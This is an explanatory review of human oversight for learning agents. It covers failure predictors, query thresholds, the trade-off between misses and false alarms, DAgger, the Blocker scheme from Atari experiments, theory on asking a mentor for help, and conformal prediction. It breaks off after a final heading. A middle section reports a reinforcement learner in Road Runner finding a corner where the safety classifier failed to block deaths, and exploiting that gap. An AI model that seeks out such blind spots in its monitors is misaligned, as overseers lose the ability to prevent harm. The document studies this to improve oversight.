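# Expert fatigue and missed failures in human supervision of learning agents

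## How a failure predictor decides when to call the expert

A learning agent is a robot or software system that people are still training or correcting while it acts. It makes mistakes, some of them serious, so its developers usually assign a human expert who can label, approve, block or take over its actions. No expert can look closely at everything an agent does for hours, so many systems include a failure predictor, a program that scores how likely the agent is to fail and calls the expert when the score reaches a set threshold. Each request for the expert's judgement or control is called a query.

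A low threshold tires the expert with frequent queries, most of them false alarms, while a high one lets some dangerous situations pass without human review. Only a perfect predictor would avoid both problems, and none exists. Researchers who build these systems disagree mostly about whether to control the number of queries or the number of missed dangerous situations.

At each step, the agent observes its situation and proposes an action, and the predictor computes a score. If the score is below the threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the agent stops and the expert checks the action. If the action is fine, the agent continues. If not, the expert takes control, steers to a situation the agent can handle, and hands control back. The expert's corrections are normally added to the training data, so the agent changes as the loop runs. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting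 Failures with FIRE*, tested this kind of loop on simulated robot arms.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that fit most current systems. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At every timestep *t*, the predictor outputs a failure score *s*ₜ. The detection time is the first *t* at which *s*ₜ reaches the threshold *h*, and if that never happens, the run raises no alarm. The paper's score comes from a small network that takes the large model's internal activations as input and adds under a millisecond per step. An older method trains several copies of the agent and uses their disagreement as the score, on the theory that the copies disagree where training data was thin. In either case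 the score need not be a probability, which makes it harder to weigh missed failures against unnecessary calls to the expert.

An alarm also has to come early enough for the expert to act. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, call the interval between the alarm and the failure the lead time. It has to be long enough for the expert to take over and make the correction.

### Why demonstrations alone are not enough

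Many of these agents learn by imitation. An expert performs the task while a recorder stores each situation and the expert's action. A training algorithm then fits a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) to those pairs. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning with the expert's action as the correct answer.

The weakness of behavioral cloning is that the agent's own actions determine what it sees next. Suppose the cloned policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visited, and a run lasts *T* steps. If errors didn't affect later steps, we would expect about *T*ε of them. The worst-case bound is *T*²ε, because a first error can come at any of the *T* steps and may take the agent somewhere no demonstration covered, where it can keep erring for up to *T* more steps. With *T* = 100 and ε = 1%, *T*ε is 1, while *T*²ε is 100,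 or an error at every step. Real tasks often produce fewer errors than this bound, but on some problems the number of errors does grow with *T*².

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010; conference version 2011) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The expert drives first, and the algorithm trains a policy on the recording. Then the policy drives, and for every state it visits, the expert supplies the action he or she would have taken. The algorithm adds these pairs to all the earlier ones, retrains, and lets the new policy drive. After a few rounds, the training data covers the situations that the agent's own mistakes lead to.

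The guarantee is now that the learner's performance falls short of the expert's by at most about *uT*ε, where ε is the error on states the learning policies visit and *u* is the most that one wrong action can reduce performance if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the shortfall grows at most in proportion to *T*. If a single mistake can't be repaired, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

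In the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, behavioural cloning did not improve as the human expert drove more laps. The laps were all much alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of one lap and roughly 1,000 labels each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and never showed how to get unstuck. DAgger learned to get unstuck, but it used 5,000 data points in each of 20 rounds, and its expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state.

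That last detail matters because a program can label 100,000 states and a person can't, at least not well. Ablett and colleagues point out that someone labelling a robot's recorded movements gets no feedback on whether each correction was the right size. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, raise a similar problem for live labelling, since people steer by feeling the system respond, but under DAgger the half-trained agent may be in control. The agent may also crash, which is tolerable in a go-kart game.

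### Who decides when the expert steps in

Later methods no longer had the expert label everything, so they needed a way to choose which moments to label. In human-gated supervision, the expert watches and decides when to intervene. Kelly and colleagues built their variant of DAgger this way. In their road tests, a human driver took over by turning an auxiliary steering wheel, kept sole control until the car was safe again, and returned control by pressing a button. Only driving under human control provided new labels. In simulation, the resulting policies learned faster and more steadily than DAgger's, measured by collisions and road departures per metre.

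The expert has to watch the agent constantly. According to a footnote in the same work, the method does not suit domains where the expert cannot quickly spot and react to danger. Robot-gated supervision removes the need for constant watching by letting the agent's software decide when the expert steps in, but *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) points out that someone then has to define the criterion. The software needs two criteria, one for calling the expert and one for returning control to the agent. A common rule for the second compares the action the agent would take with the expert's action and returns control once the difference is small.

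The calling criterion is the harder of the two to get right. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, recorded a human supervising a simulated car and compared the human's judgments with an uncertainty score that had a fixed threshold. When the car in front made a sudden right turn, the human judged that an intervention was necessary, but the score stayed below the threshold. On a curve that a better-trained agent could manage by itself, the score still triggered a call for help. Cai, Peng and Zhou picked these two moments to motivate a rival method, so they show that a fixed threshold can miss necessary interventions and request unnecessary ones, but not how often it does either.

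### Four outcomes, two rates and a curve

A prediction can turn out in four ways.

| | Predictor calls the expert | Predictor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Situation is dangerous** | Hit (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| **Situation is safe** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct silence (true negative) |

The miss rate is misses divided by all dangerous situations, and the false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by all safe ones. These denominators often differ enormously in size. Neither rate gives the share of queries that concern real danger, which depends on how rare danger is. The query rate, queries divided by everything the predictor scored, comes closest to the workload the expert experiences. Podolinsky and colleagues treat the false-alarm rate as an operational metric and the detection of failures as the safety metric, and they complain that guarantees for earlier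 detectors often covered only the false-alarm rate.

Moving the threshold changes both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of dangerous situations caught (one minus the miss rate) against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. The curve runs from the corner where the predictor never calls the expert to the corner where it always does, and a score with no predictive value follows the diagonal between them. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Raising the whole curve takes a better predictor, because a new threshold only selects another point on the same curve. The area doesn't indicate which point to choose.

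Drawing the curve requires knowing what would have happened without the expert, but once the expert takes over, nobody can see whether the agent would have crashed. As Gao and colleagues note, an alarm isn't false just because the expert then prevented the failure. The usual solution, which is easy to do in a simulator, is to let the agent run without intervention. Ablett and colleagues let saved versions of their agent run for 200 episodes to success or failure, then computed the curves.

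### The same alarms counted three ways

Published rates also depend on whether the authors count steps, actions or episodes. A step is one tick of the control loop. An action may span several steps. For example, one of the robot policies studied in *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) predicts 50 movements at a time and executes the first five before it plans again. An episode is a whole attempt at the task.

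In a hypothetical example, a robot arm makes 100 attempts of 200 steps each, and each action commits it to five steps. Ninety attempts succeed and ten fail. The last 50 steps of each failed attempt are dangerous. A predictor scores every step, and nobody intervenes. It flags 78 safe steps, each in a different action, across 36 of the successful attempts. It also flags 100 of the 500 dangerous steps, two in each of 50 actions, across nine of the ten failed attempts. An action or attempt counts as flagged if any of its steps is flagged.

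| Counting unit | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 78 of 19,500 (0.4%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Action | 78 of 3,900 (2%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Episode | 36 of 90 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

Measured per step, this predictor rarely interrupts the expert and misses most of the danger. The same predictor catches nearly every failure when measured per episode, but it interrupts two in five successful attempts. It is therefore meaningless to compare one group's per-step false-alarm rate with another's per-episode rate, or to quote a false-alarm rate from one row and a miss rate from another.

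Episode counts and average detection times can both make a monitor look better than it is. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a successful run counts as correct only if the monitor gives no warning, but a warning at any timestep of a failed run counts as a hit, even if it comes after the robot has dropped the cup. Podolinsky and colleagues count a hit only if the alarm comes no later than the onset of failure. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) averages detection time only over failed runs in which the monitor fired, so missed failures do not raise the average.

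Episode length can make a failure predictor look more accurate than it is. A failed attempt tends to run until time is up, while a successful one ends when the task is done, and a longer run gives the predictor's score more chances to peak. In 500 simulated episodes, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found that a simple check on whether successive actions agree reached an area under the ROC curve of 1.000 when scored over whole episodes, but this result was an artefact of episode length. Comparing only episodes that have lasted equally long avoids the problem.

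Counting by steps avoids this but needs someone to mark when danger began. The annotators for *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for vision-language-action models, found that moment clear when a robot broke something but ambiguous in many other cases. If a robot got stuck, they marked the failure a few seconds after the trouble began. If an attempt looked plausible until time ran out, they marked the end of the run. Ma and colleagues criticise *SAFE*'s training labels for marking every step of a failed attempt as failure, which mislabels the normal steps at the start. With such labels, the arm in the invented example would have 2,000 "dangerous" steps instead of 500, and its per-step miss rate would rise from 80% to 95% even though the alarms were the same.

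### Ten thousand actions and an unerring expert

With the unit fixed, we can put numbers on the trade-off. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous. Suppose also that the expert recognises every dangerous action they are asked about, which is unrealistic because experts tire and make mistakes. The predictor has two settings.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
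| Miss rate | 4% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 2% |
| Misses among 50 dangerous actions | 2 | 10 |
| False alarms among 9,950 safe actions | 1,990 | 199 |
| Queries in total | 2,038 | 239 |
| Queries about real danger | 48 (2.4%) | 40 (17%) |

Because safe actions outnumber dangerous ones by 199 to 1, the expert's workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Even at the high threshold, five in six queries are for safe actions. Switching to the low threshold catches eight more dangerous actions but adds 1,799 queries, or about 225 for each additional dangerous action caught.

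Whether that is a good bargain depends on what a query and a miss cost. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is dangerous. Asking costs one query, whatever the answer. Not asking costs *p* times the cost of a miss, on average. So the agent should ask when

*p* > (cost of a query) / (cost of a miss).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a query, the agent should ask whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/50, or 2%. With a penalty of 1 for each query and 50 for each miss, the low threshold has a total penalty of 2 × 50 + 2,038 = 2,138, and the high threshold has 10 × 50 + 239 = 739. Never asking would have a penalty of 2,500. The low threshold is better than the high one only when a miss is worse than about 225 queries.

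Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if more than 2% of the queries it adds concern real danger. Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 1,799 queries, of which only eight, or 0.4%, concern danger. The share among all queries at the low threshold is 2.4%, but it exceeds 2% only because it includes the 239 queries the high threshold would have made anyway. The same condition fixes a slope on the ROC curve. At 50 to 1, the best threshold is where the slope is about 4, and the slope between the two settings in the table is only 0.9.

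The rule requires two inputs that are hard to obtain. The first is a reliable probability of failure. A raw failure score of 0.02 doesn't necessarily mean that two in a hundred such actions end badly. The second is the ratio of the harm from a failure to the burden of a query. An engineer might be able to weigh a dropped cup against a minute of the expert's time, but an injured bystander is much harder to weigh, and the burden of a query presumably differs between the tenth of the day and the thousandth.

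Much of the disagreement in the field is about how to set the threshold when nobody can state that ratio with confidence. One approach is to allow no misses, which rules out both thresholds in the example. Another is to cap the miss rate. A cap of 5%, for instance, selects the low threshold and means accepting its 2,038 queries. A third is to cap the workload. A budget of 250 queries selects the high threshold and means accepting its ten misses. The fourth is to set no figure in advance and adjust the threshold according to the expert's reactions, lowering it when the expert has to step in uncalled and raising it when the expert dismisses a query.

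## Treating every missed catastrophe as unacceptable

A car that drives too slowly while it is learning loses a few minutes, but if it hits a pedestrian, driving well afterwards cannot undo the harm. Many people would not accept even one miss that leads to harm like that, however many queries it saved. If a miss is infinitely worse than a query, the agent should ask whenever there is any chance of danger.

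Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, applied this standard to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to increase a numerical reward. They call an action catastrophic if the human overseer would not accept it under any circumstances, even at the start of training, and they let the overseer decide which actions qualify. They write that an algorithm that chooses when to ask the human "must have no false negatives". For every new kind of catastrophe, it must either block the action itself or make sure the human is watching.

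A reinforcement learner can't avoid every catastrophe on its own, because it learns that an action is bad by taking it. Practice in a simulator helps only if the simulator is accurate. Saunders and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate people well enough for many of the tasks that involve them, where safety matters most. Human demonstrations give the agent a safer starting policy, but further training can introduce catastrophes that weren't in the demonstrations.

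### A human blocks, and a classifier learns to block

In their scheme, a human sits between the agent and its environment. At each step, the human sees the current situation and the action that the agent proposes. If the action is catastrophic, the human sends a safe one to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty. A program records every situation, every proposed action and whether the human blocked it. After about 4.5 hours, the experimenters pause the game and train a classifier, called the Blocker, to reproduce the human's decisions. The Blocker then permanently replaces the human.

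The Blocker predicts failures, but once the human has stopped supervising, it replaces the actions it flags instead of alerting anyone. A false alarm therefore takes none of the expert's time, and false alarms only have to be rare enough for the agent to learn the task. Saunders and colleagues chose the threshold with this in mind. The developer can start with a very low threshold, at which the Blocker stops many harmless actions, and raise it gradually until the agent can learn.

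This procedure doesn't guarantee that a suitable threshold exists. If some catastrophes score lower than harmless actions that the agent needs, the developer has to either let the Blocker miss some catastrophes or block those harmless actions, which would keep the agent from learning.

### Three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three Atari video games, with two of the authors as overseers. Losing a life in an Atari game does no real harm, so they designated certain events as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. A player can avert each of these at the last moment, so the overseers needed no skill at the games. The games ran slowly while a human oversaw the agent, then at normal speed for the 12 to 24 hours when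 the Blocker took over.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents overseen by a human and then by the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from about one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but the target was zero.

After the human's shift, other agents received a large negative reward for each catastrophe, but nothing blocked them from causing one. They never stopped causing catastrophes in any of the games. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to forget what it learned earlier as it learns new things. They tested a blocked agent and found that, while it was still learning, it attempted to enter the forbidden zone 0.012 times per episode. Removing the randomness from its choices did not help (0.079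 attempts), but when they also stopped the learning, the attempts ceased. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3.

A long record of safe behaviour is weak evidence that an agent still in training will stay safe, which is a good reason never to switch the Blocker off. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

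### How the agent found a gap

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker failed after 16 million frames. In this game, an agent that dies at exactly the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points come more easily than on the second. Reinforcement learners often discover this trick. The Blocker detected the usual version of it, and deaths were rare for a long time. Then the agent found another version, in which it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Road Runner looks different in that position, which is presumably why the Blocker did not detect the danger. The death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

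This is the experiment's best evidence for demanding no misses at all. A miss rate measured on past data is informative if misses are accidents that recur at a steady rate. Here the agent scored more points whenever the Blocker missed, so training pushed it towards the one kind of death that the Blocker let through. Exploiting this gap became the agent's normal way of playing, even though the gap had been too small to notice during the human's shift.

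How widely the lesson applies depends on whether a catastrophe earns the agent reward. Most crashes earn a robot nothing, so it has no incentive to seek them out. The Pong agent had an incentive because it had learned to prefer the forbidden zone, and it still found no gap in the supervision. But its catastrophe, moving too near the bottom of the screen, is about as simple as a catastrophe can be.

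### Mistakes in the expert's labels

After the failure, Saunders and colleagues checked the 20,000 frames of training data for mistakes in the human labels, spent only 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, a factor of 20. The corrections may not account for all of the improvement in Road Runner, since a retrained network differs from the old one in other ways and the agent's search for exploits involves luck. They also corrected the Space Invaders labels by hand, so one of the two perfect results also relied on rechecked labels.

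The developer chooses the threshold so that the Blocker has no false negatives, but can count them only against the human's labels. The standard therefore requires the Blocker to catch only what the human caught. Suppose the overseer lets a fatal move pass and the program records it as safe. The Blocker then trains on that move as a safe example, and a test that uses the same labels counts the Blocker's failure to block it as correct.

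Safety depends on the number of end-to-end misses, which are dangerous situations that get through because either the predictor did not flag them or the human looked and did not see the danger. The overseers in this experiment had chosen the catastrophes themselves and watched slowed-down games for a few hours, and they still made mistakes. They could correct these mistakes afterwards because the frames were saved, but an expert who approves a real robot's fatal action cannot undo it.

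### Why a safer agent costs more to supervise

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time that a Blocker requires as

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*,

where *t* is the time per label, ρ is the number of observations the human has to watch for each catastrophe that turns up, and *N* is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. They give values for the agent they used in Pong, and for a hypothetical one that already avoids the forbidden zone almost always.

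| | New agent | Agent that rarely errs |
|---|---|---|
| Time per label | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Observations per catastrophe | 166 | 100,000 |
| Catastrophes needed | 120 | 120 |
| Total human time | 15,936 s (about 4 hours) | 9,600,000 s (about 110 days) |

The 110 days are 24-hour days, so an expert who worked eight hours a day would need more than 330 days to teach a classifier where the bottom of the screen is.

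The Blocker learns from the catastrophes the agent attempts. If the agent attempts them half as often, the expert has to watch twice as long to collect the same number of examples. The figure of 100,000 comes from the Pong experiment, where the agent reached roughly that rate after 200,000 frames, once it had learned to stay out of the zone. The scheme takes little of the expert's time only while the agent errs often. An agent that learns quickly makes things worse, because its catastrophes become rare before the Blocker has seen enough of them. Yet a developer who cares about safety will want to start with the most careful agent available.

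Other catastrophes would take more human time to prevent than Pong's. Training the Blocker on a varied class of catastrophes takes more than 120 examples. Showing that it rarely misses also takes more than 120, because a classifier that missed one catastrophe in 40 would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 120. Some dangers also appear late in training. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that period might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch them.

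One of their proposed remedies is to let the expert rest while the agent is far from danger. In some environments, the program could hold back any action that might lead somewhere new, and the expert could check it later. This would save a great deal of time, but they insist on no false negatives here, because the expert can rest safely only if the program misses nothing. A program that reliable would already solve most of the problem the Blocker was built to solve.

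### Cheaper labels and a longer view

They also suggested seeking out catastrophes. Xu, Liu and colleagues did this in *Look Before You Leap* (2021), using simulated tasks where a sliding puck, a two-jointed arm or a four-legged walker had to avoid an obstacle or boundary. They often started the agent right beside the obstacle, and they hid the collision penalty during labelling so that the agent would not learn to stay away. The human marked only contact with the obstacle as unsafe, without having to predict collisions, which cut the time per label from 0.8 to about 0.1 seconds. Labelling took about three hours for the puck and the arm and about five for the walker.

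At 0.1 seconds each, three hours is enough for 108,000 labels, about five times as many as the Pong overseers produced in four hours. But Xu and colleagues recognized that a developer can start an agent next to a danger only after somebody has thought of that danger. The Road Runner agent died in a corner that nobody had thought about. Hiding the penalty is also acceptable only where collisions do no damage, as in a simulator, or where someone intercepts every collision.

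The drawback of such quick labels is that when a fast puck is about to touch the obstacle, it may be too late to brake. In one version of the puck task, the puck's top speed is 0.025 units per step and its speed can change by at most 0.002 per step, so a puck at full speed needs 13 steps to stop. Xu and colleagues therefore added a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. Before each action, their program uses the model to predict the next several states and passes each one to the Blocker. If the Blocker's highest predicted probability of catastrophe exceeds a threshold, a planning program takes over and steers away early.

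Xu and colleagues compared their method with their own adaptation of the 2017 scheme, which used the same Blocker without the look-ahead. This version worked for a puck that could stop at once but failed on the other tasks. With look-ahead, catastrophes in the two puck tasks came close to zero but did not reach it. That is a very good result for most engineering purposes, though still a failure on the view that one catastrophe is too many. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that someone has to understand the task well enough to make the look-ahead sufficiently long.

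### When an agent has to keep asking

We can't tell from these experiments whether a cleverer rule would let the expert retire safely. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treated the question mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, an agent meets *T* situations in turn. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what he or she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. Small risks therefore add up. If the risk is one in 10,000 per step, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe is about 37%.

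The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own. A regret of 0 means the agent is as safe as the mentor, and a regret of 1 means the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe and the agent certainly caused it. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink as *T* grows, which would allow any number of fatal errors if spread thinly enough. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero. They also want the number of queries to be sublinear, so that the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero as *T* grows. For example, an agent that asked √*T* times would ask on 1% of 10,000 steps and 0.1% of a million.

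To learn anything from an answer, the agent must be able to apply it to similar situations. The assumption, called local generalization, is that for any two situations *x* and *x*′,

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′),

where *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, μ is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe, and *L* is a constant. Put simply, if the mentor's answer was safe in a nearby situation, it is almost as safe here.

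Even with this assumption, any algorithm whose queries are sublinear in *T* has, in the general case, a worst-case expected regret that goes to 1 as *T* grows. If the share of situations the agent asks about shrinks to zero, there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the agent knows in advance every situation it will meet.

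In the proof, situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, which is cut into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is very slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. Suppose *T* is a million, *L* is 1, the agent asks 1,000 times, and there are about 31,600 sections. The agent never asks about at least 97% of the sections, so it has to guess there, and it will guess wrong roughly 484,000 times. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most one in 63,000, but together they leave the agent about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe. That chance approaches zero in longer runs if the numbers of queries and sections grow in the same way.

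Few real tasks are like this, with the right answer flipping at random tens of thousands of times along a line. But the theorem rules out any general guarantee that an agent will ask less and less and remain safe. Asking about a fixed 5% of situations forever doesn't guarantee safety either.

### When queries and losses can both fade

Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, meaning that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies with limited complexity. They prove that regret and the query rate can then both go to zero under either of two conditions.

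One condition is that the class has finite VC dimension and the situations are "smooth". The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is nearer than *c* metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule would brake for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer. Smoothness means the environment can't concentrate its situations too heavily in any small region. The alternative condition drops smoothness and lets an adversary choose every situation, but it requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes such an adversary can force on a learner. This requirement is much stricter than finite VC dimension, and even the braking rules fail it if *c* can be any number in a range.

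The algorithm queries the mentor at random moments and gives more weight to the policies in the class that agree with the answer, which keeps the number of mistakes low. It also asks whenever the mentor has not chosen the proposed action in an earlier query close enough to the current situation. Any mistake it makes without asking is therefore close to a situation where the mentor chose the same action, and local generalization limits how dangerous that mistake can be. Because the mistakes are few and each carries little risk, the total risk goes to zero.

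*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must do a job as well as avoid disaster. In this setting, the agent's actions determine which situations it meets later, some moves can never be undone, and nobody resets the environment. Without a mentor, the task is hopeless in general. If one of two doors leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent misery, an agent that knows nothing else can only guess. With a mentor, and under similar conditions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its query rate goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an environment with infinitely many states and irreversible moves.

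If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps with a query shrinks in proportion to *T* raised to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). The following figures are for a million steps and leave out the constants, which could make them better or worse.

| Numbers that describe a situation | Share of steps with a query |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, though a good encoding might need far fewer. These are upper bounds, and an agent might do better in practice, especially if it starts with recorded demonstrations. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs to measure perfectly how far a new situation is from old ones, which amounts to a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. The guarantee is valid, but it assumes a detector with no false negatives,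 which is very close to what a safety engineer hoped to get from the guarantee.

### What the theorems assume about the mentor

The mentor in both papers answers every query before the agent acts and follows a fixed policy, so it answers the same situation the same way at the first query and the five-hundred-thousandth. The mentor can be imperfect, but the guarantees only ensure that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each step has about a 37% chance of getting through a million steps without one, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

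The model assumes that the number of queries has no effect on the quality of the expert's answers. The agent tries to limit its queries, but the model doesn't account for fatigue. A tired expert who approves in the afternoon what they would have blocked in the morning is not following a fixed policy, and the agent can't tell the two answers apart. The assumption of consistent answers is also least believable when the expert must answer many queries, which is when the theorem relies on it most. If each situation is described by ten numbers, the bound allows for over half a million answers in a million steps, all assumed to be consistent, whereas the Atari overseers made errors within 20,000 frames.

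If no mentor is available, the agent can refuse to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has a policy known to work in familiar situations and can either follow it or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They show that an agent that always acts on its first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can face an infinite expected loss. They also show that a cautious algorithm that acts only in situations close to familiar ones can bring its average loss per step down to zero if the situations all come from one fixed distribution.

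No expert gets tired under this arrangement, but whoever wanted the job done loses out. It also requires that doing nothing is safe, which isn't true for a car in the fast lane. And when the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. Liaw and Plaut prove that when every situation is far enough from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss will shrink. A single attempt might be catastrophic, but an agent that always refuses may be giving up rewards it could have taken safely.

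## Capping the miss rate and letting queries follow

A developer can decide what share of failures the predictor may miss, say 5%, and set the threshold to stay within that limit. The expert then answers however many queries result. The developer allows some misses because no test on recorded failures can show that a predictor never misses; one that misses a few percent can still pass by luck. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) defend these priorities in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, arguing that an unnecessary warning may only be an inconvenience, while a missing one can be catastrophic.

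Every threshold implies how many queries a miss is worth, even if the developer chose it by capping the miss rate and never stated that number. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the threshold that kept misses under 5% was the better choice only if a miss was worse than about 225 queries, so a developer who picks that cap has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that a miss is that bad.

### How recorded failures set the threshold

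The usual tool is conformal prediction, a statistical technique that makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. It needs a predictor that gives every situation a danger score, and a record of *n* real failures that the predictor did not train on. If *a* is the allowed miss rate, the developer takes three steps:

1. Sort the danger scores of the *n* recorded failures from lowest to highest.
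2. Compute *k*, the whole part of *a* × (*n* + 1).
3. Call the expert whenever a score is at or above the *k*-th lowest score on the list.

To see why this works, add the next failure to the list, which makes *n* + 1 scores. If that failure is drawn like the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ordering. The predictor misses it only if it scores below the *k*-th lowest recorded score, which would put it in one of the *k* lowest places. So

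probability of a miss ≤ *k* / (*n* + 1) ≤ *a*.

The first of these is an equality when there are no ties. Ties can only make misses rarer, because the predictor also calls the expert when a score equals the threshold.

| Recorded failures | Allowed miss rate | *k* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5% | 0 | None: always call the expert |
| 19 | 5% | 1 | Lowest recorded score |
| 39 | 5% | 2 | Second-lowest recorded score |
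| 99 | 1% | 1 | Lowest recorded score |

Nineteen failures are therefore enough for a 5% cap, but a 1% cap needs 99. Luo and colleagues use a slightly different rule and find that about 30 failures give good results at 5%. With 30 failures, the threshold is still the lowest recorded score, so a single failure that happened to look harmless can determine the expert's workload.

The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the recorded failures and the next one is equally likely. This is weaker than the usual assumption that all the data are independent. Luo and colleagues point out that moments from the same drive are related to each other, but each can still be exchangeable with moments from other drives. The assumption fails if the agent or its surroundings change, and training changes the agent.

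The drawback of the weaker assumption is that misses can come in clusters. Each failure has at most a 5% chance of coming without a warning, but one miss may make the next more likely. Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to an individual driver, who will probably never have more than one collision. They concede that the guarantee may be less comforting to a company with a large fleet, because many of its warnings could fail at once.

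### What the cap costs in queries

The calculation doesn't use safe situations, so it doesn't limit false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on how well the score separates dangerous situations from safe ones.

Luo and colleagues built a warning system for drivers on top of an existing program that forecasts where nearby cars will go. It warns the driver when another car is forecast to come too close, counting cars in the direction of travel as closer than cars to the side. They tested it on two public collections of real driving, taking one trajectory from each scene. About 50 to 70 dangerous examples were enough to set the threshold. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound, and the false-alarm rate on one of the collections was generally well below 1%.

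In the second, harder test, a neural network estimated whether a gripper would pick up and carry an object, and the system had to warn of failed grasps in a set of synthetic examples. With a 5% cap, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successes. Raising the cap to 10% increased the misses to 10% and reduced the false alarms to 4%.

In the example of 10,000 actions with 50 dangerous ones, those rates would mean about 1,140 queries under the 5% cap and 440 under the 10% cap. The stricter cap would catch two or three more dangerous actions but require 700 more queries. Whoever sets the cap may never see this tradeoff, because they only have to specify the miss rate.

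Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's estimate with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the cap, as the proof requires, but false alarms rose to between 90% and 95%. If the score contains no information, catching 95% of failures requires stopping 95% of all cases. A worthless predictor can therefore be certified to miss at most 5% of failures. A developer who reads only the certificate can't tell that the predictor is worthless, though the expert would soon notice the false alarms.

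Having too few recorded failures has a similar effect, even when the score is good. Luo and colleagues prove that, for warning rules based on the ordering of scores, capping the miss rate at *a* with *n* recorded failures leads to a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (*n* + 1)*a*. With nine failures and a 5% cap, that is 50%. To reach this minimum, the rule must use the lowest recorded score as its threshold half the time and call the expert regardless of the score the other half.

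The developer can seek out dangerous situations when recording data. Only failures enter the calculation, so they can be far more common in the recordings than in use, provided they are the same sorts of failure.

### Failures that only a person can recognise

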